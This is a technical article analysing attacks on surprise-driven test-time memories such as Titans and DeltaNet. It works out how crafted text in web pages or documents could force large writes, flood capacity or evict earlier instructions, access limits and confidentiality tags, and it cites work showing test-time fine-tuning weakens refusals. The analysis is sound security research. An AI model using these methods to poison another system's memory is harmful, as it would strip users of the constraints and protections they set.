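# Attacks on surprise-driven memory in models that update weights at test time

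## Memories that learn while the model reads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most models carry earlier text forward with attention, which keeps a record of every token in the current context. A smaller family of models replaces or supplements that record with a fixed-size memory, which is a matrix or a small neural network whose weights change while the model reads. In several recent designs, the size of each change depends on surprise, a measure of how badly the memory predicted the input. Titans, which Google researchers published in 2025, is the fullest example.

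Under an update rule of this kind, a passage the model predicts badly changes the memory more than one it predicts well, so someone could in principle write a passage to push something into the memory or push something else out. How much they could achieve depends on the exact form of the rule. The rules have grown more elaborate in steps, each repairing a weakness in the one before.

### Attention and its growing list

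For each token, an attention layer multiplies the model's internal representation, x, by three trained matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q. The key is an address to write to, the value is the content to write there, and the query is an address to read from. The model appends each new token's key and value to a list. To read, it takes the dot product of the current query with each key in the list, uses the softmax function to convert these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), a primer on the whole family of models, gives the equations.

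The list keeps every key and value, so it grows with every token. As Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) explain in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model must scan the keys and values of all earlier tokens for each new one, so the work per token rises in proportion to the length of the context. Practical systems therefore set a maximum window and discard what falls outside it. A memory of fixed size keeps the work per token constant. Tandon and colleagues built a 3-billion-parameter model that combines attention over a short window with weights that absorb the rest of the context. At 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention.

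Compressing a long context into a fixed-size state loses information. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, found that Mamba, a popular model with a fixed-size state, stopped gaining from extra context after about 16,000 tokens, while a transformer (the standard attention-based model) kept improving up to 32,000. Many designers therefore combine the two approaches. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes hybrids that add a limited amount of attention to make up for what a fixed-size state cannot hold.

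### From adding to correcting

The simplest fixed-size memory comes out of attention itself. Without the softmax, the arithmetic of attention can be regrouped, and the list of keys and values collapses into one matrix M. Irie and Gershman show that the two forms give identical outputs. This is linear attention, and its update is

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

where the subscript t counts tokens. The product vkᵀ is a matrix that returns v when multiplied by a key k of length one. Reading is the multiplication Mq, which returns a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. If the stored keys are at right angles to one another, a query equal to one of them returns its value exactly. If they overlap, the readings mix.

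The idea is older than the transformer. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed fast weight programmers, in which one network with fixed weights generates the weight changes of a second network as inputs arrive. Irie and Gershman trace linear attention and most of its successors, including Titans, to this work.

*SWGDN* (2026) points out that the additive rule in linear attention writes without checking what the memory already returns for the key, so repeated or conflicting entries accumulate. Suppose the memory returns 3 for a key of length one, with a single number standing in for the value vector. If a new token has the same key and the value 5, the memory returns 8 after the additive write, which is neither the old value nor the new one.

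The delta rule repairs this. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff devised it in 1960 for training simple networks, and in 2021 Imanol Schlag and colleagues made it the write rule of a sequence model, DeltaNet:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Mₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The term in brackets is the error e, the value to be stored minus what the memory currently returns for that key. The model computes the write step β from the token. In the example, the error is 5 − 3 = 2. With β = 1, the memory then returns 5, so the new value fully replaces the old one. With β = ½, it returns 4. If the memory had already returned 5, the error would have been zero and the token would not have changed the memory.

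Under the additive rule, the size of a write depends only on the token's own key and value, but under the delta rule it also depends on the gap between the new text and earlier text. This matters for security because someone writing the new text can try to widen that gap.

### The memory as a model in training

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Define the memory's loss on an input as half the squared error, ℓ(M; x) = ½‖M(k) − v‖². For a matrix memory the gradient of this loss is −ekᵀ, and a step of size β against the gradient is exactly the delta rule. Sun and colleagues turned this observation into a general recipe, the test-time-training layer:

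Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Here θ is the write step, the same quantity as β when the memory is a matrix. M no longer has to be a matrix, which is an advantage because a matrix can represent only a linear relation between keys and values. Sun and colleagues wanted a memory that could represent more, so they also tried a two-layer network. Later work calls the gradient in this formula "surprise". For a linear memory, the gradient's size is the length of the error times the length of the key. Sun and colleagues note that a memory with this rule retains the inputs that produce large gradients.

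The model now has two nested training loops. The inner loop updates M while the model reads, during both training and use. The outer loop is the ordinary training done before use. It sets everything else, including the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, the parameters from which the model computes θ, and usually the starting weights of M. This requires differentiating through the inner updates, which means taking gradients of gradients.

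Only the inner loop runs after release, so a person who supplies text cannot alter the outer-loop weights. They also cannot directly choose a key, a value or a write step. They choose tokens, which the frozen weights translate into these quantities. Anyone with a copy of the weights can compute that translation for any candidate text, while others have to guess it or learn it by trial. The attacker also benefits because θ depends on the token, so the text that produces the error also influences how strongly the model acts on it.

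Updating after every token is slow because each gradient depends on the memory left by the previous token. Sun and colleagues instead process tokens in chunks of 16 and compute all the gradients in a chunk from the memory at its start. *Double-Take* (2026) reports that later systems use much larger chunks. Each token's error is computed without the updates from earlier tokens in the same chunk.

An ablation (an experiment that adds or removes parts one at a time) by Sun and colleagues in 2024 bears on whether designers could give up the dependence on error. A linear memory whose weights start at zero reduces to linear attention if the whole sequence forms a single chunk, because every error then equals the value itself. In their 125-million-parameter model, replacing one chunk of 2,048 tokens with chunks of 16 lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) from 14.05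 to 12.35, the largest improvement in the series. The model already contained other refinements, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between additive and error-correcting writes. It does suggest that much of the benefit comes from gradients that take account of what the memory already holds, and an attacker would exploit that same dependence.

### Titans: momentum and a forget gate

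Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, kept the error loss and the gradient step and added two terms:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

S is the update that the model adds to its memory at each step. Momentum, η, is the fraction of the previous update that the model carries into the next one. Behrouz and colleagues introduced it because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising steps, which makes the memory miss important text that comes next. With momentum, the earlier surprise still affects the memory's updates when that text arrives.

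The forget gate, α, is the fraction of the whole memory that the model erases at a step, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It is meant to free room in memory when sequences may run to millions of tokens. The model computes new values of α, η and θ from each token.

Continuing the earlier example, suppose the memory returns 3 for a key of length one, and the new value is 5. Let θ and η both be ½ and α be 0.1, and suppose the previous update raised the reading at this key by 0.4. Momentum contributes 0.2 and the new error contributes 1, so S adds 1.2. The forget gate reduces the old 3 to 2.7, so the new reading is 3.9. The gate also lets a token weaken content at addresses it never wrote to. An unrelated entry, stored at a right angle to this key and untouched by the previous update, falls from 10 to 9. The delta rule alone would have left that entry unchanged.

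The memory in Titans is usually a network of two or more layers, for which such sums are only approximate. The model normalizes keys and queries to length one, so an attacker cannot enlarge a write by making the key longer. In the linear case, the attacker can enlarge it only by increasing the error or the write step.

*Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) illustrates the intended behaviour with a memory that summarizes a serious financial report. If the next input is a picture of a banana peel, the gradient is very high and the input gets priority for storage. If the model predicts an animal word and the next word is "cat", the gradient is low and the model can skip it. The banana peel has nothing to do with the report, so it may be an important anomaly or rubbish, and the error term is large in both cases. Only the trained gates could treat the two differently, for instance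 by assigning a small θ to kinds of text that were useless during training. How well they would do this against text written to mislead them would have to be tested.

A developer who removed one of the Titans memory module's added parts for safety would make the module perform worse. On its own, the full module reached a perplexity of 27.01 and an accuracy of 92.68% on a long-context test. The figures were 28.98 and 87.12% without momentum, 29.04 and 85.60% without the forget gate, and 28.49 and 85.34% with a linear memory in place of the deep one. The differences between architectures were larger in one of the tests that hide a fact in irrelevant text. At 16,000 tokens, the Titans module found the fact 80.6% of the time, while DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and the test-time-training layer all scored zero.

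The position of the memory in the larger model also affects what reaches it. Behrouz and colleagues tried three arrangements:

- In "memory as a context", the model cuts the text into segments. Attention reads each segment together with whatever the memory returned for it, and the output of attention, instead of the raw text, then goes into the memory. Crafted text arrives there already mixed with its surroundings, which should make the resulting keys and values harder to predict from outside.
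- In "memory as a gate", the input goes to the memory directly, while attention over a short window runs in parallel. The model then combines the two results.
- In "memory as a layer", the memory comes first and attention works on what it returns. A corrupted reading would therefore pass into the attention layer as well.

Titans is related to many other designs. *KDA+* (2026) traces one series of them, which began with additive writes and then adopted the delta rule. Gated DeltaNet combined that rule with a forget gate, and Kimi Delta Attention then gave separate channels of the memory their own rates of forgetting. In *ATLAS*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the error on the latest token with the error over a window of recent tokens.

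These papers use some of the same letters for different quantities. In *Titans*, α is the fraction erased, but in *ATLAS* it is the fraction kept. Sun and colleagues use η for the write step, while *Titans* uses it for momentum. Irie and Gershman use half the squared error as the loss for the delta rule, and under that convention θ and β are equal. *Titans* defines its loss as the full squared error, which doubles the gradient, but omits the factor of two when it writes the gradient out.

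### How long a write lasts, and who can make one

Most of these memories are short-lived. In Sun and colleagues' layers, every sequence starts from the same initial weights, so nothing written during one sequence carries over to the next. *ATLAS* similarly states that once the system clears the memory, typically no learning remains for a new, independent context. This reset also erases anything an attacker has written to the memory.

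If each conversation starts from fresh weights, corrupting the memory affects only the current conversation, so a user who does it mostly harms their own session. The more serious threat is a third party whose text enters someone else's context through a document, a web page or the output of a software tool. Suppose a user asks an assistant to check a contract against three web pages. The user's instructions, the contract and the pages all pass through one memory, in the order the model reads them. A passage on the second page can disturb what the memory stored earlier and take up room that later material needs. A single context can also include many documents by different authors, since Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans scales beyond two million tokens.

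In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) describe attackers in the same position who target a different kind of memory. They point to research assistants that read scientific papers, and to authors who have already hidden instructions for language models in such papers. Such instructions, known as prompt injection, work only if the model obeys them. An attack on the memory doesn't depend on obedience, because the memory changes as the model reads the text. Le Mercier and colleagues write that a model might lose a constraint stated earlier, a limit on who may access something, or a tag marking information as confidential.

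The error depends on what the memory holds when the crafted text arrives, and a third party, such as someone who writes a web page, seldom knows what else the user has loaded. Even with a full copy of the weights, a third party must write text that produces large errors across many possible states of the memory.

If memories persisted from one session to the next, one poisoned document could influence answers to questions the user had not yet thought of, and an attacker would have many more chances to add to the damage. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) tests a memory bank that accumulates over 30 sessions, and cites earlier work in which a fact stated in the first session could still be recalled in the tenth. That bank uses a different mechanism from the Titans rule, but persistence would have the same effect with either.

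An attacker may aim for a forced write, flooding, or eviction. A forced write is an unusually large change to M caused by one crafted input. It does harm only if a later query reads from the affected address. In a linear memory without a forget gate, for example, a large write changes no answer if no later query overlaps its key. Flooding uses up the memory's capacity, the number of key-value pairs it can return without error, through many writes that may each be unremarkable. Behrouz and colleagues worry that this could happen even with non-adversarial text, and give that as a reason for letting attention filter what the memory receives. Eviction is the loss of earlier content. It can happen because a new write overlaps an old key, because the forget gate opens, or because a store with a fixed number of places drops one item to admit another. A forced write or flooding can cause eviction,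 but an attacker who opens the forget gate needs neither.

### The state of the evidence

Searches of the research literature in December 2026 found no published attack on a Titans-type memory. This may be partly because researchers have had little to attack. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation by other researchers, reports that the original results were difficult to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified. The largest model in the original experiments had only 760 million parameters. The absence of published attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

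The closest measurements come from Mamba and from image classifiers that go on adapting to unlabelled pictures after deployment. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* notes that crafted pictures can worsen such a classifier's results on ordinary ones, and warns that studies may overstate the danger by assuming too powerful an attacker. These classifiers change their weights during use, as a Titans memory does, but they do not store keys and values for later retrieval. In Mamba, Le Mercier and colleagues used short phrases to overwrite much of what the model had read. Mamba has a fixed-size state and forgets at a rate that depends on the input, but its writes do not depend on an error.

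*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) is somewhat less closely related. It showed that briefly fine-tuning a language model's weights before it answers can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, even though the weights return to their original state afterwards.

None of these experiments tests a key-value memory that makes larger writes when its error is larger. The available evidence on such memories comes from calculations using the published update equations. The calculations are exact when the memory is a matrix and a rough guide when it is a deeper network.

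## What one input can change in the memory

The harm that one token can do depends on how far it moves the reading of a later query q. For a matrix memory without momentum, the Titans update is

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + θₜeₜkₜᵀ

Multiplying both sides by q and subtracting the old reading, Mₜ₋₁q, gives

change in the reading of q = −αₜMₜ₋₁q + θₜ(kₜ·q)eₜ

The first term is forgetting, which removes the same fraction of every reading, whatever the token's key. The second term is the write, which moves the reading in the direction of the error. The size of this move is the write step times the length of the error times the overlap between key and query.

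Later tokens then act on what the first one wrote. Call the written part W = θekᵀ. A later token with key k′, write step θ′ and forget gate α′ turns it into

(1 − α′)W − θ′(Wk′)k′ᵀ

Here Wk′ is what the first write added to the reading at k′. If the two keys are at right angles, Wk′ is zero and the first write is simply multiplied by 1 − α′. If the keys overlap, the later token's error includes the first write's contribution, and the model corrects for it. With α′ = 0.01 and θ′ = 0.5, a second token with the same key leaves 49% of the first write, while one whose key is at a right angle leaves 99%. Later benign text on the same subject could therefore repair some of the damage.

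Suppose the write step is 0.5, the error has length 2 and the overlap is 0.3. The write moves the reading by 0.5 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.3. After 100 more tokens with α = 0.01 and keys at right angles to the first, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the write remains, so the reading is still off by about 0.11. With α = 0.001 it would be off by 0.27, and with α = 0.05 by less than 0.002. Content from before the attack decays at the same rate, so forgetting alone does not reduce the crafted text's effect on a reading relative to that of older text.

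An attacker can try to raise the write step, the error, the overlap or the share that survives. The write step and the error depend on the crafted token and on what the memory already holds. The overlap also depends on a question someone else will ask later. Two random directions in a 128-dimensional space typically overlap by about 0.09, so an attacker who knows nothing about the question cannot count on an overlap of 0.3. Survival depends on the gates and keys of later tokens, which the attacker controls only until the crafted passage ends.

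### Overlap and survival in trained models

Waide and Lieck (2026), in *Decision Titan*, put a Titans memory into an agent that learns from recorded episodes. The agent receives a series of instructions, waits, and then has to repeat them in order, losing one point for each mistake. By then the instructions are outside the attention window, so the agent can retrieve them only from the memory. When each instruction came with an identifying number that appeared again at recall, the agent made no mistakes. When the only cue was a single signal to begin, it lost about 5.7 points per episode, compared with 9 for random guessing. Waide and Lieck explain that the query must resemble the earlier key for the memory to return the stored value. The memory would likewise return the content of a crafted passage only if something in the later question resembled it, so a passage that uses the terms a user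 is likely to ask about should have a better chance of being retrieved.

Waide and Lieck's measurements of the forget gate show the limits of the simple formula. In one successful run with a wait of 100 steps, α stayed near 0.3. At that rate, only 0.056% of a write would remain after the 21 updates before recall, but the agent recalled its instructions. They attribute this to momentum, which the formula leaves out. Two models that learned a shorter version of the task without momentum had α near 0.05, at which half of a write survives for about 13 updates. But when they lengthened the wait, these models failed at about the same rate as the models with momentum. Waide and Lieck concluded that the forget gate was not the limiting factor and that later updates had probably corrupted the memory's contents.

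Some other trained memories seem to work less like lookup systems. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied a language model and an image classifier that write keys and values into a small network. When they used keys in place of queries to read from the memory, the language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.18, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.34% to 79.18%. The swap should have ruined recall if the memories looked up stored items, and Liu and colleagues conclude that they mix features instead. If Titans behaves in the same way, an attacker could not predict which queries a write will affect from how similar their subjects are, though someone with a copy of the weights could still compute it. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans but did not test it. Titans also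 uses a different loss from the models they tested. In those models, the gradient at the memory's output is the value with its sign reversed, regardless of what the memory already returns.

*TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of a mismatch between keys and queries in models based on Titans. It adds a step that projects each query onto recent keys before reading from a local memory, and removing this step raised perplexity from 21.04 to 22.01. The projection is a sum over the keys in the current chunk, so a repeated key pulls queries towards itself more strongly. An attacker might be able to increase the overlap between a key and the queries by repeating the key, although the paper did not examine this.

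The analysis by Liu and colleagues also covers a memory that is a deeper network with a linear last layer. The write term becomes θ(φ(k)·φ(q))e, where φ stands for the activations (the numbers that the hidden layers pass to the last layer). Keys and queries in Titans have unit length, but this does not fix the length of φ. Unless the memory normalizes its activations too, a token that produces large ones can make a bigger change than the linear formula allows. The update also alters the hidden layers, which changes the readings of content stored much earlier.

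### Scaling instead of selection

Popular accounts describe Titans as if it stored only some tokens. In the post with the banana-peel example, Behrouz and colleagues write that the model updates its long-term memory "only with the most novel and context-breaking information". The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the more unexpected information is, the more likely Titans is to store it.

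The model writes every token to memory, in proportion to the token's gradient and the write step. The update equations don't select tokens by a threshold or a probability of admission. The model comes closest to rejecting a token when the write step is near zero, but even then the token's forget gate acts on the whole memory. A token that the memory predicts perfectly adds no new error to write, but it can also cause forgetting.

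Titans writes every token to memory, even those with small errors, so a patient attacker can use text that never looks unusual. For example, ten tokens might have keys at right angles to one another, and each token might have an error of length 0.2 and an overlap of 0.3 with the same query. With a write step of 0.5, each token moves the reading by 0.03. If the errors all point the same way and forgetting is negligible, together they move it by 0.3, as much as the single token with an error of 2 in the earlier example. A filter that admitted only errors above 1 would block all ten and admit the single token. Some other memories do admit or discard tokens by their score, so an attacker can try to manipulate the ranking.

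Unsurprising text also gradually degrades what the memory already holds. Waide and Lieck observed that the weights changed slightly at every update, even during the wait, when there was nothing relevant to store. Their best model, trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps, performed perfectly on waits of up to 175 steps but began to fail on longer ones.

### Three paths into and out of the memory

The three versions of Titans produce the formula's key and value in different ways. In the version called memory as a context, both come from the output of attention, which has processed the segment together with earlier readings from the memory and a few trained vectors that stay fixed during use. After the write, the model uses attention's output to read the updated memory, then multiplies that output by the new reading to produce the result.

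Outside text shapes the write only indirectly, but this hinders an attacker less if the crafted passage fills a whole segment, because the attacker then knows the surrounding text and only the memory readings remain hard to predict. Attention can also spread a crafted token's influence to later tokens in its segment, so that one token alters several writes.

When the model reads from the memory, attention offers some protection because it can give little weight to a corrupted reading. Behrouz and colleagues present this as an advantage of the design, since attention can determine whether the current text needs the long-term memory at all. Attention does not filter the final multiplication, which combines attention's output with a reading from the memory that the crafted text has just changed. Damage can therefore reach the result even when attention gave little weight to the earlier readings.

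In memory as a gate, the input reaches the memory directly, so the write is easier to predict, at least in the first block. Any later blocks receive input that attention has already mixed. A short convolution blends each key and value with those of neighbouring tokens, but an attacker who controls the whole passage can account for this.

In this version, attention does not take the memory's readings as input within the block, so the model can still use recent text even if the memory has lost it. The block then multiplies the outputs of attention and memory, so a corrupted reading can suppress or amplify parts of attention's output. The model normalizes both outputs first, which should stop a very large reading from dominating the result, but a reading that points in the wrong direction would still distort it.

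A corrupted reading has the most influence in the memory-as-a-layer arrangement, because attention works on the memory's output. It can change both the content that attention passes on and which tokens attention weights most heavily. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduce the effect by carrying some of the original text past the memory. According to Behrouz and colleagues, memory as a layer is the most common arrangement in models that combine attention with a recurrent memory.

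A designer could choose memory as a context to make writes harder to control without losing accuracy on long texts. In the hardest of the original tests that hid a fact in 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text, it found the fact 95.2% of the time, compared with 90.4% for memory as a layer and 88.2% for memory as a gate. Memory as a layer was the fastest to train. Nobody has yet measured how well attacks work against the three versions, so their relative safety is inferred from their architecture.

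### How much the output depends on the memory

A memory that the rest of the model barely uses is a poor target. *Titans Revisited*, the independent reimplementation, tested this directly by removing parts of small models, mostly of the memory-as-a-context type, to measure what each part contributed. The tasks were filling in hidden words in news articles, recommending films and forecasting the temperature of electrical transformers.

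For the hidden-word task, sequences of 128 tokens were split into segments of 32, while a comparison model applied attention to the whole sequence. The F1 score in the table is another measure of accuracy, and higher is also better.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention over the whole sequence | 5.58% | 0.0420 |
| Attention within segments | 5.39% | 0.0400 |
| Segments and memory | 5.59% | 0.0429 |
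| Segments and fixed vectors | 5.23% | 0.0399 |
| Segments, memory and fixed vectors | 5.51% | 0.0431 |

Cutting the text into segments lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, and adding the memory made up the loss. These are small differences between weak models, which identify only about one hidden word in eighteen. Larger segments gave better results but required more computation. In this version, attention also processes a reading from the memory for every token, so a segment of 256 tokens takes as much computation as ordinary attention over 512.

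The memory's contribution to film recommendations is harder to judge. The right film appeared among the top five suggestions 14.3% of the time with the memory and 14.0% with attention alone. The study also reports that mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the right film appears in the list, rose from 0.34 to 0.44. That score is doubtful because the comparison model gets 0.45 while placing the right film in the top ten only 26% of the time, and under the usual definition a model with that top-ten rate could not score above 0.33. In forecasting, the memory worked without attention and had a slightly lower squared error than the best comparison model, 0.487 against 0.493.

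In a further test, the reimplementation study froze everything except the memory and let it keep learning from news text. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy and F1 had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and they fell slowly with more passes. This suggests that changes to the memory alone had little effect on the output. But the test used ordinary text and average scores, which would barely change if an attack corrupted the answer to one question.

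Storing something also does not guarantee that the model can retrieve it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a tiny Titans model, of the memory-as-a-context type, on sets of 10, 25 and 50 facts. The model fitted all of them in training, but its accuracy was only 0% to 40% when it had to complete a fact freely and 45% to 85% on multiple-choice questions. The paper proposes a rival storage system and its Titans model was very small, so the comparison may favour the rival. The results still suggest that many crafted writes would never appear in an answer.

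How a model feeds memory readings back into its main computation also matters. Laird and Clark (2025), in *On Memory*, combined four kinds of memory with five ways of feeding readings back, in models that predict what an agent will see in a maze. A memory that writes through gates without computing an error performed best, ahead of a simplified Titans memory. Placing readings in front of the input, as in the memory-as-a-context design, or adding them to the model's internal representation worked better than the other three methods. The methods that make a memory most useful probably also give a corrupted reading the most influence, though Laird and Clark did not test corrupted readings.

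The chunks used to compute gradients are separate from the attention segments. Larger chunks speed up training but worsen the model's predictions. Li and colleagues trained Titans models with 150 million parameters and found an average perplexity of 25.07 with chunks of 8 tokens and 27.13 with chunks of 256. Reaching the same training loss took 19.5 hours with chunks of 8 and 3.7 hours with chunks of 128. A larger model trained with chunks of 64 performed best when it was also run with chunks of 64. An operator who wanted to change the chunk size after training, for instance to make the memory respond faster to its own errors, would probably have to retrain the model to avoid losing quality.

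The memory contributes little to many of these averages because most of the text the model needs is already within attention's window. The model had to rely on the memory in the tests that placed instructions or hidden facts far outside that window. A user's early instruction in a long session, or a figure near the start of a long contract, is therefore a much better target than anything in the last few paragraphs.

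## Crafting inputs that the memory finds surprising

Because Titans uses keys of length one, an attacker who wants a larger gradient from a linear memory has to find text with a larger error. The length of the error cannot exceed that of the new value plus that of the current reading:

|e| = |v − Mk| ≤ |v| + |Mk|

The error reaches this limit only when the new value points exactly opposite to the reading. If both have length 1, the error is then 2, and a write step of 0.5 changes the memory by 1. A value at a right angle to the reading gives an error of 1.41.

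### How high the ceiling is

The length of the value is limited because models of this kind usually normalize a token's internal representation, x, before multiplying it by the value matrix, and Behrouz and colleagues keep that matrix fixed while the memory learns. For example, if the normalized x has length 32 and the matrix multiplies the length of any vector by at most 0.1, no text can produce a value longer than 3.2.

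Titans also passes its values through SiLU, whose output never falls below about −0.28. If this is the last step before the write, two long value vectors cannot be exact opposites. Two unit vectors with no negative components differ by at most 1.41, so the practical ceiling may be closer to 1.41 than to 2.

The reading is harder to limit, because an attacker can lengthen it with earlier text. If two keys have an overlap of 0.9 and the attacker stores 1 at one and −1 at the other (single numbers again stand in for values), the memory's output has to change steeply in the direction that separates them. A key of length one in that direction would return 4.47, although the attacker never wrote a value longer than 1. With a write step of 0.5 and no forgetting, this reading reaches about 2.2 after ten passes over the pair and about 3.9 after thirty. The attacker would still need text whose key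 points in that direction.

In some designs, the size of the gradient depends on more than the size of the error. Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, analysed the code of the two test-time-training layers that Sun and colleagues released. Both apply layer normalization, which rescales a vector's components to a standard spread, to the memory's output before comparing it with the target. This adds a factor of 1/s to the gradient, where s is the output's spread before normalization. With everything else equal, an output with a tenth of the spread gives ten times the gradient. A small constant in the code caps 1/s at 1,000, which is a very loose limit. An attacker could exploit this by looking for keys at which the memory returns a vector whose components are almost equal.

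The gradient of a memory with several layers has no fixed upper limit either, because it also depends on the memory's own weights. In the simplest example, a memory multiplies a key of 1 by two weights in turn. If both weights are 1, the memory returns 1, and if the correct value is 3, the error is 2. The gradient for each weight is, in magnitude, the error times the other weight, so the whole gradient has length 2.83. If both weights are 2, the memory returns 4, and a correct value of 6 gives the same error but a gradient of length 5.66. If both weights are zero, the gradient is zero however large the error. An attacker might therefore use early text to enlarge the memory's weights and later text to produce larger gradients.

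Such gradients can explode even without an attacker. Tandon and colleagues, whose model updates ordinary network layers as it reads, warn that this can easily happen by chance when each step is based on a single token. They instead average the gradient over about 1,000 tokens, which also dilutes the contribution of any one crafted token.

### Repetition and contradiction

If an attacker repeats one statement, the statement soon stops being surprising to a memory that corrects its errors. The table shows four writes to an empty linear memory with β = 0.5.

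| Writes | Errors | Total size of the writes | Final reading at the first key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same key, value 1 each time | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Same key, values 1 and −1 in turn | 1, 1.5, 1.25, 1.375 | 2.56 | −0.31 |
| Four keys at right angles, value 1 each time | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Repeating the same value halves the error with each write, so the writes can never total more than the original gap. Alternating the values makes the error settle at 2/(2 − β), which is 1.33 here. New keys at right angles to all the old ones also keep the error high, but a memory with 128-dimensional keys can hold only 128 such keys. After that, every new key overlaps with a stored one, though an unrelated value will still produce a large error.

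The alternating sequence makes the largest writes but leaves the weakest reading, because the writes largely cancel. It also erases older content no faster, since each write with β = 0.5 removes half of what an earlier text left at that key, whatever the new value is. Endless contradiction would help an attacker mainly against a system that ranks tokens by error size. To replace a stored fact, an attacker does better to contradict it and then keep repeating the new version. If the memory returns 1, three writes of −1 have errors of 2, 1 and 0.5 and move the reading to −0.75.

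To contradict a stored value, the attacker must also produce nearly the same key. Hu simulated this in 128 dimensions by storing an old value and then a new one, adding random noise to the key each time. The score was the reading's similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. With β = 1, the score was 0.999 when the keys were identical, 0.738 when noise reduced their overlap to about 0.76, and 0.128 when it reduced their overlap to about 0.16. Keys and values are computed from the same x, so repeating a word in the same setting produces the old value as well as the old key. The attacker needs a passage that changes the value but barely changes the key, perhaps one that makes a different claim about a familiar subject.

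Trained models may learn from repetition much more slowly than the table suggests. In a 760-million-parameter model, Hu found that the typical write step, adjusted for the length of the key, ranged from 0.0014 to 0.042 across layers. Under the plain delta rule, halving the error would take about 16 repetitions at the higher figure and about 500 at the lower. Hu cautions against reading such numbers as the time a real model needs to revise a fact, because layer normalization changes the dynamics. Still, they suggest that a repeated statement could keep producing sizeable errors for a long time, although each write would be small.

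Repetition is also more effective inside a chunk, because the model measures the error for every copy of a statement against the same old memory. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, tested a version of this on ordinary text by writing the prompt into some of a language model's weight matrices, using up to 8,192 tokens at once. When they added up the writes, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on long-context tests fell from 55.8 to 12.6. They attribute this to frequent or repeated keys, whose writes accumulate and dominate the result. When they solved for all the tokens jointly, which evens out the influence of different keys, the score rose to 59.7.

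Some memories use a loss based on the dot product of the memory's output and the value, which makes writes to a linear memory purely additive. An attacker gains nothing extra by contradicting what such a memory has stored, but can keep adding to the same entry by repeating an input.

Even in the layers with a squared-error loss, the comparison with the memory's current prediction may matter less than one would expect from the equations. Hu removed that prediction from the error while keeping the rest of the gradient. Perplexity on *War and Peace* rose by only about 3% in the two models tested, whereas freezing the memory multiplied it by more than four. The remaining gradient still depended on the memory through the normalization, so the layers did not become purely additive. But text that contradicts the memory may have less of an advantage in these layers than in a plain delta-rule model.

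### Failing to reconstruct and failing to predict

The error in Titans measures how poorly the memory reconstructs the current token's value from its key, whereas surprise in the everyday sense is closer to failing to guess what comes next. *In-Place Test-Time Training*, a 2026 paper on adding test-time weight updates to existing language models, notes that a reconstruction objective is not guaranteed to help next-token prediction.

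Tandon and colleagues use next-token prediction directly. Their loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss has no upper limit. A token with a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and one with a probability of one in a million gives 13.8. However, the gradient at the model's output is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all the others, so its length cannot exceed about 1.41.

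The gradient comes close to this maximum when the model assigns almost all the probability to one token and a different one appears. In a random string, where the model spreads probability over thousands of tokens, the gradient's length is only about 1. A well-known phrase with the wrong ending can therefore produce a larger gradient at the output than gibberish can. The layers below may amplify or shrink this gradient before it reaches the weights that change.

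Ouyang and colleagues propose a method that falls between the two. The key is the activation inside a layer at the current token, and the value comes from the model's internal representation at the next token. During training, they drop the error term so that they can process many tokens in parallel. They restore it when the trained model reads a prompt, by fitting the weights to the prompt with a regression. Text that changes subject abruptly should score high on surprise, because the next token's representation would differ sharply from what the layer produces for the current token.

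A passage can be easy to predict but hard to reconstruct, or the reverse. A proverb is easy to predict because it appeared many times in the training data, but a newly reset memory has not yet stored its keys and values, so the reconstruction error may be high. A shuffled list of words from earlier in the document is hard to predict because the order is random, but the memory should reconstruct each word well in layers near the input, where keys and values depend mostly on the word itself. An attacker who chooses text by its low probability under a language model may therefore choose badly against a Titans-type memory.

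Lufkin, Figliolia and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Associative Memories*, measured reconstruction error in a trained 800-million-parameter model with a Gated DeltaNet memory. They gave it a few simple sentences about grass and sky, repeated many times and interrupted midway by one sentence containing a "magic number". In the layer they plotted, the error rose to nearly 0.4 at that sentence and stayed high across all 23 of its tokens. Ordinary text showed no pattern this clear. Averaged over 1,000 long books, the error drifted downwards as the model read, but it varied widely between books and between layers.

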